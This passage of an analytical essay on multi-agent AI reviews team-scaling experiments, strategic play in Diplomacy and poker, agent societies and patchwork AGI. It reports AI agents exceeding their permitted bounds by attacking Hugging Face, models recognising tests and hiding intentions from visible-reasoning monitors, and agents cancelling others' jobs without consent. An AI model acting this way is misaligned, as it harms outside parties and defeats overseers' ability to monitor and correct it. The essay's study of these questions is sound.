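where a(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for one attempt, about 1.54 for ten and about 2.51 for a hundred. On a task that involved classifying the nodes of a network, single agents had a mean of 52.1 and a standard deviation of 11.8, and teams of ten had a mean of 79.0 and a standard deviation of 8.5. The formula predicts

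- 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51 ≈ 82 for the best of 100 agents, and
- 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54 ≈ 92 for the best of ten teams.

Working together raises the mean enough to make up for having a tenth as many attempts. A single team of 100 gets only one attempt, so it wins only if its mean is higher still, and here the mean was falling. The formula is less accurate when many attempts fail or scores reach a ceiling, but it correctly predicted the winner on 9 of the 12 tasks.

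I am cautious about the decline beyond 64 agents because Wang and colleagues ran each large team size only one to five times per task. In teams of 64 and 100, the forum's index also listed only the newest and unread posts, so good ideas may have been harder to find, and with a better forum the peak might come at a different team size.

Adding a manager did not help either. When one agent assigned the work and the others could report only to it, the teams did worse than separate agents on all three tasks in the comparison. Workers had to wait for the manager and could learn from each other only through it. In the December 2025 study, however, teams with a coordinator did best on financial analysis. A manager may be more useful when the task has clear parts to hand out than when all the agents are trying to improve the same solution.

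Larger groups have a different problem when nobody can check the answer. In *Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026), a study from NTT Research and Harvard, each agent saw a small piece of a hidden flag, and the group had to name the country. In the experiment on group size, agents running on GPT-4o, a much older model, exchanged messages in pairs. The average share of agents that ended with the right answer was highest in groups of 16 and fell in larger groups. Small groups often agreed on the wrong country. Larger groups did so less often, but they were more likely to split into two lasting camps, one for the right country and one for a country with a similar flag.

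In one case the flag was French and the competing answer was Peru, whose flag is red, white and red. An agent that sees blue can rule out Peru, but one that sees only red and white may be convinced the flag is Peru's. Suppose 20% of agents see something that convinces them of France, 5% see something that convinces them of Peru, and the rest go along with what they hear. A group of four has a 41% chance of having no agent convinced of France. A group of 16 has at least one agent convinced of France 97% of the time and none convinced of Peru 44% of the time, so the correct answer often spreads without opposition. A group of 64 nearly always has agents convinced of each answer, and both sides keep persuading some of the undecided.

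This explains the camps but not quite the drop in average accuracy, which Pavlova and Tanaka's model reproduces only if undecided agents also accept one answer more readily than the other. The researchers caution against applying their findings directly to deployed swarms, and the number 16 surely depends on the model, the flags and the rule that agents talk in pairs. If the agents could test a guess against the whole flag, they would stop disagreeing at once.

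Groups made of copies have a further weakness, because copies tend to make the same mistakes. If 11 agents are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 75% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the vote is right 60% of the time, no better than a single agent. Copies can also make the same choices. When Anthropic had 30 agents start building a game together, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In another test, a swarm was free to create anything impressive, and over half the agents chose one of the same two kinds of program. In the flag game, the best teams mixed GPT-4o with GPT-5.4, which had similar accuracy alone but made different errors.

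Some of these coordination problems are shrinking as models improve. Anthropic also had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of code contributions that made it into the project dropped steeply as the groups grew, because the contributions conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their contributions in, mainly by working on separate files. Sonnet 5 agents worked on shared files and still got theirs in. All the games were bad, however, so better coordination did not yet lead to a better game.

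### Speed or new ability

People who study these results disagree about whether extra agents can solve harder problems or only solve the same problems sooner. If extra agents only make the work faster, a single agent would reach the same result given enough time.

Naam argues that parallel work has diminishing returns, like training compute or thinking time. On harder problems, he says, the returns shrink especially fast and may stop altogether. He finds that the measured gains are far lower than those assumed in models that predict an intelligence explosion. He argues that even millions or billions of copies of today's AI models would be unlikely to make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems. He accepts that the data are limited and that better ways of dividing problems could change his conclusions.

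The Opus 5.5 results fit this view well for groups larger than ten, since groups of 10 or 30 agents caught up with 100 agents. Anthropic's test on finding security flaws in 15 software projects also fits. Within each project's core code, a coordinating group of 45 Mythos Preview agents and a set of separate agents needed a similar number of tokens per flaw. The group found more flaws per token overall, with 266 flaws for 27 million tokens against 21 for 6.5 million, but the separate agents were told to search only the core code, and about half of the group's flaws were elsewhere.

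The formula for the best of N attempts also supports Naam. Going from ten teams to a million raises the expected best result by only about 3.3 standard deviations, which may not be nearly enough to solve a problem where the typical attempt falls far short.

The main evidence in favor of teams is the game LP85, which a solo agent did not come close to finishing with the same total number of actions as the team. Wang and colleagues found something similar on the network task, where more time did little for a lone agent that had stopped making progress. Doubling its time from 6 to 12 hours raised its average score from 52.0 to 52.7, while adding a second agent for 6 hours, which used the same total agent time, raised the score by 5.4 points.

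A defender of the speed-only view could reply that five times the budget is still a small multiple. A lone agent might also do better if it kept careful notes and regularly restarted with an empty context window, which would give it some of a team's advantages. Neither experiment rules this out. To test it, someone would have to give such an agent 50 or 100 times the normal budget on games like LP85 and see whether it ever finishes them.

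I think the evidence favours the view that a small team has some real extra ability on tasks where agents can check their progress, at least over a single agent of the kind people run today. That advantage depends on the model. Park and colleagues note that GPT-6 Astra now succeeds easily on ARC-AGI-3, so a newer model can do alone what Sonnet 4.6 could do only in a team, or not at all. We can infer little about a million agents from gains with five or ten. Naam's opponents would most need to show that a large group can reach results that a group of ten on the same model could not reach with more time, and nobody has shown this.

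## Strategic reasoning in games and in the Hugging Face incident

The agents that worked on Navier–Stokes shared an aim, as did the agents in nearly all the teams that researchers have compared with single agents. Strategic reasoning matters when agents' aims differ, because an agent's best choice can then change even if its own aims stay the same.

Suppose agents A and B each need a computer for the night, and two are available, one fast and one slow. If both ask for the same one, B has priority, so A gets nothing. The table gives the value of each outcome to A and then to B.

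| | B asks for the fast computer | B asks for the slow computer |
|---|---|---|
| A asks for the fast computer | 0, 8 | 10, 3 |
| A asks for the slow computer | 6, 8 | 0, 3 |

B always gets what it asks for, so it asks for the fast computer, and A does best by asking for the slow one. The next night B has a different job, for which the slow computer is worth 9. B will now ask for the slow computer, so A should ask for the fast one. A's own payoffs haven't changed, but it gets nothing if it repeats its earlier choice.

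If one person owned both agents, the agents could add the values on the first night and choose the larger total, 6 + 8 = 14 over 10 + 3 = 13. Neither would gain by misleading the other. With separate owners, A would gain 4 by convincing B that the fast computer was broken, so B has to consider why A is telling it anything.

### Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy is largely about this problem. Seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. Their promises are not binding. In November 2022 Meta announced Cicero, a program that played the game in ordinary English. As *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) explains, Cicero combined a language model for dialogue with a separate system for strategic reasoning. The strategic system predicted the other players' moves from the board and the conversation and chose Cicero's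 moves in response. The language model then wrote messages to suit the plan.

Meta's paper in *Science* reports that Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league, scored more than double the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. It had learned from records of many earlier human games, but its opponents were strangers. No Priors, a podcast that interviewed Cicero's co-creator Noam Brown, said Cicero could lie, scheme and build trust. However, *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan et al., 2024) found that Cicero beat people mainly through its choice of moves and was poor at deceiving and persuading them.

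Cicero is therefore good evidence that a machine can model opponents, but its designers built its opponent-modelling component specifically for Diplomacy. A general language model has to model opponents without such a component, and early attempts went badly. In *SPIN-Bench* (2025), only three models, o1-preview, o1 and GPT-4o, could finish a minimal single-player version of Diplomacy. Others failed at basic steps such as attacking a neighbour's units, so they hardly reached the stage of strategic play. Later in 2025, *Democratizing Diplomacy* introduced a harness intended to let any language model play the full game with negotiation.

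### Poker and the problem of predictable play

Poker allows more exact measurements. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had language models play two-player Texas hold'em against a superhuman program owned by GTO Wizard, a poker-training company. The program approximates a Nash equilibrium, which in a two-player game like this is a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. Each model played 5,000 hands, and a statistical correction removed much of the luck from the results.

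The best model, GPT-5.3, lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand). GPT-4 lost 136, and a player that folded at every chance lost 65. Strong professionals win about 5 per 100 hands in their own games. Losses had fallen by almost nine-tenths in under three years, but the best model was still far behind the program. The opponent was unfamiliar, and the models could not learn its habits because each hand was independent.

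A player could lose little against this program and still be easy to exploit. Provost and colleagues illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors, where the equilibrium is to choose each option a third of the time. A player who always chooses rock breaks even on average against an opponent who does that, but anyone who notices the habit can win every round. An opponent can also exploit a milder habit. If a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always chooses paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of a quarter of the stake per round.

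GTO Wizard's program doesn't adjust to exploit its opponents' habits, so the benchmark doesn't measure how exploitable the models are. Provost and colleagues still judge them "likely highly exploitable". Before the shared cards are dealt, for example, GPT-5.3 re-raises only with its very best hands, so an opponent who notices can fold whenever it does. The models also seemed to consider only the cards they held, not the range of hands their bets might suggest. Some of the losses came from GPT-5.3 misreading the suits of its own cards, which it did in about 2% of hands.

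*Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) offers weak evidence that models adjust to their opponents. Six language models played poker against two crude programs, one that bet all its chips whenever it could and one that folded whenever it could. All six models made money, nearly all of it from the program that bet everything. They also folded 80% to 90% of hands, more than at ordinary tables. But a sensible player folds most hands when facing an all-in bet, whoever made it. Stronger evidence of opponent modelling would be if the models called the all-in program's bets more often than those of a player who goes all-in only with strong cards.

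*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest on the data-science platform Kaggle that gives models more opportunity to learn about each other. Each pair plays 20,000 hands in blocks of 100. Within a block, each model sees the full history, including both players' private cards from every earlier hand, and is instructed to depart from equilibrium play only to exploit the opponent's habits. Each pair plays every sequence of cards twice, with the seats swapped, which reduces the effect of luck. Total winnings still reflect both adaptation and ordinary skill. Hiding the history in some blocks and measuring how much worse each model does could separate the two.

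Poker tests need this many hands because luck matters so much. In *Poker Arena* (2026), seven models played 1,000 hands across 50 tournaments. Claude won the most chips but came fifth on an average of nine measures of skill, while Grok came first on that average and second on chips. The chip order may mean little because 1,000 hands is a small sample. In the GTO Wizard test, GPT-5.3's result had a standard deviation of 3 big blinds per 100 hands after a correction that cut it to a third. Without the correction, and with 1,000 hands instead of 5,000, it would be about 3 × 3 × √5 ≈ 20 big blinds per 100 hands, or four times a strong professional's usual winnings, though tournaments with several players will have a somewhat different spread.

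Skill at one game is also a poor guide to skill at another. In chess on Game Arena, Gemini 3 Pro was rated 1325 and Claude Opus 4.5 was rated 236, a gap at which the stronger player should take more than 99% of the points. In poker, which involves hidden information, Opus 4.5 lost 22 big blinds per 100 hands against GTO Wizard's program and Gemini 3 Pro lost 30, a difference that luck could explain.

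All of these poker and chess results come from models that are now old. *PokerSkill* (May 2026) claims in its title expert-level play by language models without training or solvers, the programs that compute near-equilibrium strategies. The best current systems may therefore play much better than GPT-5.3 did. Testing whether they are also hard to exploit requires an opponent that studies them and adapts.

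### Training among other agents

Brown left Meta for OpenAI in 2023. Understanding AI drew on his 2026 interviews to report the main public details of OpenAI's multi-agent training. OpenAI sometimes trains its models in environments that contain other agents, gives them tools to message one another, and encourages them to achieve objectives together. Brown called this "a very difficult thing to train". Earlier reasoning models had learned to reason alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. He mostly credits the later success to stronger and more general models, and has not said what else OpenAI changed.

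Brown had long thought that other researchers guided their agents too closely. OpenAI's own 2025 slides still showed strict hierarchies, but its newer agents create structures to suit the task.

This description covers only cooperation, so it gives us good reason to expect teamwork among copies of a model but little reason to expect skill against opponents. GTO Wizard's program had an opponent in every hand because it learned by playing hundreds of millions of hands against itself. OpenAI may also train its models in competitive settings, but we can't tell from Brown's public account.

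### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents exceeded their permitted bounds by attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Understanding AI reports that hundreds of agents took part, while Xu, summarising Brown's interview with Patel, says about 1,000. The agents formed teams and divided up the work without being prompted. They called themselves a "collective" or a "swarm", and some made sacrifices for the common aim.

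In the Navier–Stokes run, people moved agents between problems and carried ideas between groups. The agents here had no such help, so in one respect this is stronger evidence of self-organisation. But they may well have learned to organise themselves from OpenAI's multi-agent training.

The incident is much weaker evidence of strategic reasoning. The agents were mostly copies of one model, so each had good reason to expect the others to cooperate. Hugging Face had opposing interests, but the teams, the division of labour and the sacrifices all concern how the agents dealt with one another. To show that the agents modelled an adversary, investigators would need evidence that the agents predicted how defenders would respond and changed their plans when those predictions changed. A capable and persistent group might succeed without making such predictions, so success alone is not enough evidence.

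According to Xu, Brown blames the incident on the model's values, not on the use of many agents. He points out that highly cooperative agents can pursue the wrong reward together just as they can pursue the right task. He also warns that models are getting better at recognising tests and at controlling what their visible reasoning reveals. These abilities are closer to strategic reasoning, since they involve an observer whose aims may differ from the model's. However, Brown's explanation is that punishing bad intentions in a model's visible reasoning may teach it to hide them. A model could learn that habit in training and follow it without predicting anything about the particular observer.

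### Agents that serve different people

Everyday uses of agents often fall between a shared goal and open conflict. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents whose users wanted different things from one shared resource. In one arrangement, a single coordinator agent served every user. In the others, each user had a separate agent, and the agents either could or could not message one another. The researchers built 77 scenarios in four settings and usually ran each arrangement 20 times per scenario.

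The table compares the coordinator with separate agents that could exchange messages, for two Claude models in three of the settings. The first two rows show the value achieved as a share of the best possible value. The last row shows the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient permanently losing theirs.

| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
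|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers share a computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Programmers share a queue before a release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Patients share a full clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, users shared a food order or a booking, and one of them made a special request. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as separate agents did. OpenAI's models also did worse as separate agents. When information about urgent patients arrived over several calls, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded with 93% of patients as coordinator and 57% as separate agents.

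Some of these failures look like conflict. In the computing setting, the GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other agents' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so about once every two runs, and Opus 5 agents never did. In more than half of the group-order runs with Claude models, agents made unsupported claims about people. But neither behaviour clearly explains the poor results. Runs in which agents interfered with others' jobs usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without interference, and Paliskara and colleagues do not establish that the unsupported claims contributed to the gap.

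Many of the failures were more mundane. As the computing groups grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the group orders, somebody had nearly always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had the message in its context only about half to two-thirds of the time. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 honoured 73% of the requests with the rule, compared with 46% when they reran the orders without it.

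That rule did not change anyone's incentives, so this part of the gap was a failure of coordination. The same is true of the clinic, where clearer booking instructions raised separate Opus 5 agents from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. The coordinator also had more information, because it received every user's request directly. A test of strategic reasoning would keep the requests and messages the same, change what one user stood to gain, and measure whether the other agents responded.

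Copies of a model can also do worse as a group when they make the same choices. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs. Groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents completed 6.0 jobs on average. The average fell to 5.1 when every agent in a group saw the same arbitrary number, and rose to 7.25 when each saw a different number. Across all groups, agents requested the main resource almost equally often in these last two conditions. The different numbers helped because they spread the requests more evenly across groups, so fewer groups sent too many or too few.

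### When no agent takes responsibility

Agents with a common goal can produce a result that none of them would have accepted alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams on two programming tasks and ten consulting tasks. On the programming tasks, a manager divided the work among eight coders, who could not message one another in the basic version.

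One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so the program had to catch 27. Even if it treated nobody else, the average cost would be

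(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445.

The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost, and teams usually gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and no more than about 5 with two less capable models. However, more capable models don't always have larger gaps. In the other programming task, a news recommender that had to trade views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models.

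Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility. Each coder concentrated on its own part, and teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients, or try to fix it. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task, but the gap fell to 4 points once the analysis accounted for those three behaviours. This is a statistical association, so it doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the whole difference. On the recommender, the link was consistent only for Opus 4.7.

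Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. Making one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better and raised the sepsis score by 26 points over the basic team. A safety document written by the manager added 15 points alone, apparently by making the coders more cautious, and the document and the lead together added 32. The combination also brought recommender teams close to the single agent with every model except Opus 4.6, which still had a gap of 8 points.

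Paliskara and colleagues found that having a lead also helped their computing groups. When the lead was told to put the most valuable jobs first, groups of four and eight users scored higher than the coordinator. But in the group orders, letting only a lead check out worked no better than running the same order again, probably because a lead, too, could place the order before reading the messages.

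## Agent societies and the idea of general intelligence from many limited agents

In games and team experiments, researchers give agents a task, and the work ends when the agents finish or run out of time. A group with open-ended generality would have to keep finding new things to learn across many kinds of task. The two main proposals for creating such a group are to leave a society of agents running and let it develop, or to connect agents with different, limited skills so that together they can do what none can do alone.

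### POET, a program that invents its own problems

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes a program from Uber's AI lab that generates problems while it learns to solve them. POET predates today's language-model agents, but it is the clearest model of a system that develops when left to run. Its problems are two-dimensional obstacle courses with gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground. The solvers are two-legged walkers, each controlled by a neural network with only about 2,800 adjustable numbers.

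POET starts with one flat course and one untrained walker, and then repeats three steps.

1. It makes new courses by randomly changing courses whose walkers already do well. It discards a new course if a walker's first score there is below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy), and it prefers courses unlike the ones it has already seen. It keeps up to 20 courses and drops the oldest to make room.
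2. It trains each walker on its own course. In each round it tries 512 slightly different versions of the walker's network and shifts the network towards the versions that scored better.
3. It regularly tries walkers on one another's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

The transfers mattered a great deal. In one run, the walker on the flat course moved without fully standing up. A copy of it went to a new course with small stumps, where it kept stumbling until it learned to stand and jump. POET then copied the standing walker back to the flat course, where it scored 349, compared with 309 for the crouching walker after the same amount of training. When the researchers left the crouching walker on flat ground for 3,000 rounds without transfers, it never learned to stand.

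Wang and colleagues also checked whether simpler methods could solve the courses that POET had solved. They trained new walkers directly on three of the courses, and the best of five attempts on each scored 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, far below the 230 that counts as a solution. Walkers lost 100 points for falling, so these ones learned to stop in front of the obstacles. The researchers then tried a sequence of courses that rose steadily in difficulty towards the target, with as much training as POET had used. This often worked on the easiest class of courses but not on the two harder ones. POET solved none of the hardest class when the researchers turned transfers off. In this small world, a population that exchanged skills solved courses that isolated training did not.

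According to *Enhanced POET* (2020), the original POET program stopped producing new, solvable courses after about 20,000 rounds because it had only a few types of obstacle with regular shapes. The courses had a maximum gap width and stump height, and the walkers' bodies could not change. An improved version that could describe more varied terrain was still producing new courses at a steady rate when its runs ended. How long POET kept producing new courses therefore depended heavily on the range of problems people had made available.

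Even the improved version produced only better walkers. Wang and colleagues expected agents that compete with one another at a fixed task to reach this kind of limit. In their view, no amount of competition at Go will produce an AI that writes poetry or invents mathematics, so the environment has to change as well. An agent society would therefore need a supply of new problems near the limit of its members' abilities, a way to identify better solutions, and a way to copy them.

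### Project Sid and Moltbook

In 2024 the company Altera placed groups of 10 to more than 1,000 language-model agents in the game Minecraft. *Project Sid* (2024) reports that the agents developed specialised roles, followed and changed collective rules, and passed on cultural and religious ideas. Altera calls the results preliminary.

These results are evidence that agents can divide labour and spread ideas without a script. They are weaker evidence of open-ended development, because a religion can spread through a group without making any member better at anything. An idea may spread through a society just because agents keep repeating it, whereas in POET a walker replaces another only if it scores higher. Language models are also trained on a great deal of text about jobs, laws and religions, so a group of them could recreate familiar institutions without inventing anything. To demonstrate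 accumulation, Altera would have to show that later agents could do things that neither earlier agents nor the underlying model could do.

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that works like Reddit, is a much larger case. It opened on 27 January 2026, and Meta acquired it in March, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026). Agents write posts, comment, vote and join topic communities, and nobody gives the group a common task. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed the forum's first eight months, in which 184,909 active agents wrote about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments.

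The number of agents active each week peaked at about 124,000 during the launch, then fell to less than a tenth of that. By October only a few tens of new agents a day were starting to post or comment, although the site still received about 10,000 posts a day. This rules out runaway growth in activity, but a smaller group could still be producing newer ideas.

Many of the patterns resembled those on human forums. A few posts attracted most of the discussion, and interest in a post fell roughly in inverse proportion to its age. This decline was almost the same for posts from February and August. Human forums also have stable patterns of attention while people discuss new things, so this stability does not show that the content had stopped changing.

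The short reply chains are slight evidence that agents did not often develop ideas through long exchanges. In discussions with at least 25 comments, the longest chain typically had three levels and rarely more than seven. This depth increased little in larger discussions, because most of the extra comments answered the original post directly. However, this part of the analysis leaves out discussions with 100 comments or more, which make up only 0.5% of posts but contain about 62% of all comments. Agents could also have built on one another's ideas in separate posts.

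Votes are the closest thing Moltbook has to POET's scores, but they are a poor substitute because a vote records only another agent's approval, and agents can approve of advice that doesn't work. De Marzo and colleagues also found that a post with ten times as many comments received only about six times as many upvotes, whereas on Reddit it would receive about ten times as many. They ruled out several explanations, including downvotes and the author's standing, but do not know the cause.

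It is also unclear how much of the activity came from people. Each Moltbook agent acts on its creator's instructions, its memory and what it reads on the site, although *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as a society with no human users in the loop. De Marzo and colleagues cite an investigation by the security firm Wiz, which found that about 17,000 people controlled 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. These figures do not show what share of the posts people prompted, and most registered agents never posted. Moltbook had no way to verify that an agent was acting autonomously. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) warns that the platform's novelty and speed raise questions about the validity of network analysis.

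Influence between agents is hard to measure for a similar reason. One agent may reply to another without the exchange affecting what either does later. Two agents on the same model may also write similar things without any contact. A better test would be to show a random half of the agents a useful new technique and, some weeks later, give all of them tasks that call for it. De Marzo and colleagues observed Moltbook without intervening and measured activity, not skill, so their data don't show whether skills or norms built up there. Some systems that rewrite their own code are closer to POET than Moltbook is, because they keep an archive of earlier agents and score each new one.

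### General ability from limited agents

The second proposal concerns what a group can do by combining its members' skills. An early version is Eric Drexler's 2019 model of Comprehensive AI Services. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) summarises it as the view that superintelligent abilities are more likely to come from many coordinated services, each limited to certain tasks, than from one all-purpose agent.

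Richard Ngo's essay *AGIs as collectives* (2020) describes a group in which every member already has artificial general intelligence (AGI), and Ngo explicitly distinguishes this from general intelligence formed by many limited agents. The members are fairly similar, may even start as identical copies, and can each play several roles. Ngo compares them to humans as chimpanzees might see them. No single human was intelligent enough to take over the world, but millions of humans who built up a culture were. Ngo also expects people to copy any AGI many times, because the copies could do more useful work. He argues that a group of general agents can be far more capable than one of them, which does not imply that agents with narrow abilities can become general by working together.

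Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, do make that further argument. They define AGI as a system that can perform any task that humans can routinely perform, and suggest that a network of agents below this level might reach it first. They call this "patchwork AGI". Their reasons are partly technical and partly economic:

- Agents have uneven abilities. A model may reason at the level of a PhD on one problem and make a silly mistake on an easier one. Differences in tools and harnesses then give agents different strengths.
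- Agents can pass work to one another. Common standards for communication, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, make it easier to find an agent with the right skill and use it.
- Combining agents saves money. A leading model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses have a reason to use cheaper specialists and software that chooses among them.

The argument also depends on most tasks being divisible into parts that at least one member can do. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents could split up or reframe a task that is too hard for any one of them. They think general ability might emerge gradually as skills accumulate, or suddenly when someone introduces a better system for assigning tasks. This could happen without anyone planning it, so people might not notice at first.

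Their example is a group of agents that can do financial analysis, although no single member can. To produce a financial report, one agent coordinates the work, a second searches for market news and company filings, a third extracts the figures from the filings, and a fourth runs code to analyse them. The coordinator then writes the summary.

But the members differ mainly in their tools. A single agent with search, document-reading and code tools might well write the whole report, so the example does not show that combining agents creates a new mental ability. Dividing the work is harder to avoid when agents have access to different information. A hospital's agent may have patient records that it cannot share, and an outside agent, however capable, would have to work with it.

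### Gaps, coordinators and the cost of delegation

A group of agents can make up for one agent's weakness only if another agent doesn't share it. Suppose each of ten agents can do 60% of the kinds of steps a job might involve. If their abilities are independent, the group can do more than 99.9% of them, because each step needs only one agent that can do it. If they all have the same strengths, the group can do only 60%. Real agents are probably somewhere in between, since many run on the same few models or on models with similar training.

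Small gaps in a group's abilities also matter more in longer jobs. If a job has ten kinds of step, and each has an independent 10% chance of being one that no member can do, the group has about a 35% chance of being able to complete the job.

Tomašev and colleagues allow people to fill some of the gaps in the agents' abilities. They acknowledge that this could make the claim trivial, because almost any group of agents would be general if a person could step in wherever they failed. They would still count the system as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if people did only narrow jobs while the agents set the objectives and coordinated the work. The Navier–Stokes run was closer to the reverse, since people chose the problems and decided which deserved more agents, while the agents did the specialised work.

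The coordinator is a more serious difficulty for the patchwork account. To divide an unfamiliar task, it has to understand what the task requires, choose suitable agents and recognise when their answers are wrong. An agent that can do this for any task may already have much of the general ability that the group is supposed to produce. But human managers regularly direct experts whose work they could not do themselves, so coordination may require less than full competence. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that a group may not need a central coordinator, because agents could buy skills from one another in a market, though each buyer would still have to judge what it needs and whether it got it.

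Delegation also has a cost. Let G be the price of having a general agent do a step, S the price of a specialist, and H the cost of finding the specialist, explaining the step and checking the result. Delegation saves money only if

S + H < G.

Suppose G is $1.00, S is $0.40 and H is $0.30. The specialist then saves 30 cents. If both agents' prices halve while H stays the same, the specialist route costs $0.20 + $0.30 = $0.50, the same as the general agent, so the saving disappears. Cheaper models would usually reduce H too, but perhaps not by much if a person has to do the checking. Tomašev and colleagues accept that high costs of this kind would keep the network sparse and delay any emergence of general ability. They expect very fast growth if common standards bring the costs close to zero.

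Another disadvantage of groups, according to Ngo, is that separate agents have to communicate through messages, whereas the parts of a system trained as a whole learn to fit together. For this reason, Ngo expects that doubling the size of one person's brain would add far more intelligence than giving that person a partner. Groups are also difficult to train because it is hard to tell which member deserves credit for a result. If one agent starts to learn a new skill and disrupts the others, the group's reward falls, and the agent learns to stop trying. But a group can reorganise itself much more easily than a brain can. One commenter on the essay doubted that a single AI would be as hard to modify as a brain. If it were easier to modify, groups would lose part of this advantage.

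### How to test the combination claim

Tomašev and colleagues propose looking for networks that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone, across a wide range of subjects. A fair test would also have to compare the team with its best single member on the same budget, counting the team's messages as part of that budget. It would have to use kinds of tasks for which nobody had tuned the agents or their harness. Otherwise a team could pass because its designers had prepared the right specialists in advance.

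The comparison also depends on how the experimenters choose the best member. Suppose one agent solves 80% of mathematical questions and 40% of legal ones, and another does the reverse. On an equal mix, each solves 60%. A program that sends each question to the agent stronger in that subject would reach 80%. The pair is then more general than either agent, but it solves no question that both agents would fail. To show that working together adds ability, the pair would have to score above 80% in one subject without falling below 80% in the other.

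Some existing experiments meet parts of this test. Park and colleagues' teams did better than separate agents on unfamiliar puzzle games. But the members were copies of one model, so they could do little to fill gaps in one another's abilities, and the games were all of one general kind. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* covered several kinds of task and reported mixed results for teams. Neither experiment tested whether agents with different weaknesses could jointly handle a broad range of unfamiliar tasks, so both leave the patchwork claim open.

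### How general single models have become

That test remains open, but individual models have become much more general. The best evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark from which Park and colleagues took their puzzle games. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games that the player has never seen, on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has at most a few keys and a way to select a cell, and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal without instructions. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

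The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It therefore scores players on how few actions they need, as well as on whether they finish. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make the games different. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs. People could solve every game, while the leading models scored below 1% in March 2026.

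By July Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official test, but The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI obtained 38.3% by changing two settings. The official setup discarded the model's reasoning after every action, while OpenAI's settings kept it and summarised older material when the context became too long. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, considered the change fair because the settings were available to every customer and OpenAI had not developed them for the benchmark.

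ARC Prize now tests models in two ways. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning and summarises long histories. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and 100%, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

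GPT-6 Astra also learned the games efficiently. In the adapted setup, it needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. The median for each level covered only the people who completed it, from a group of about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could solve the games.

The gap between the two setups may also be relevant to teams of agents. An agent that takes over a task from another usually receives messages or notes without all the reasoning behind them, much like a model in the standard setup. GPT-6.2 Astra scored much lower in the standard test than in the adapted one, even though the standard test cost $24,200 and the adapted test $4,100. Agents in a team hand over work far less often than once per action, so the loss would probably be smaller. But the result suggests that dividing a task can be expensive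 when much of what an agent has learned is hard to put into a message.

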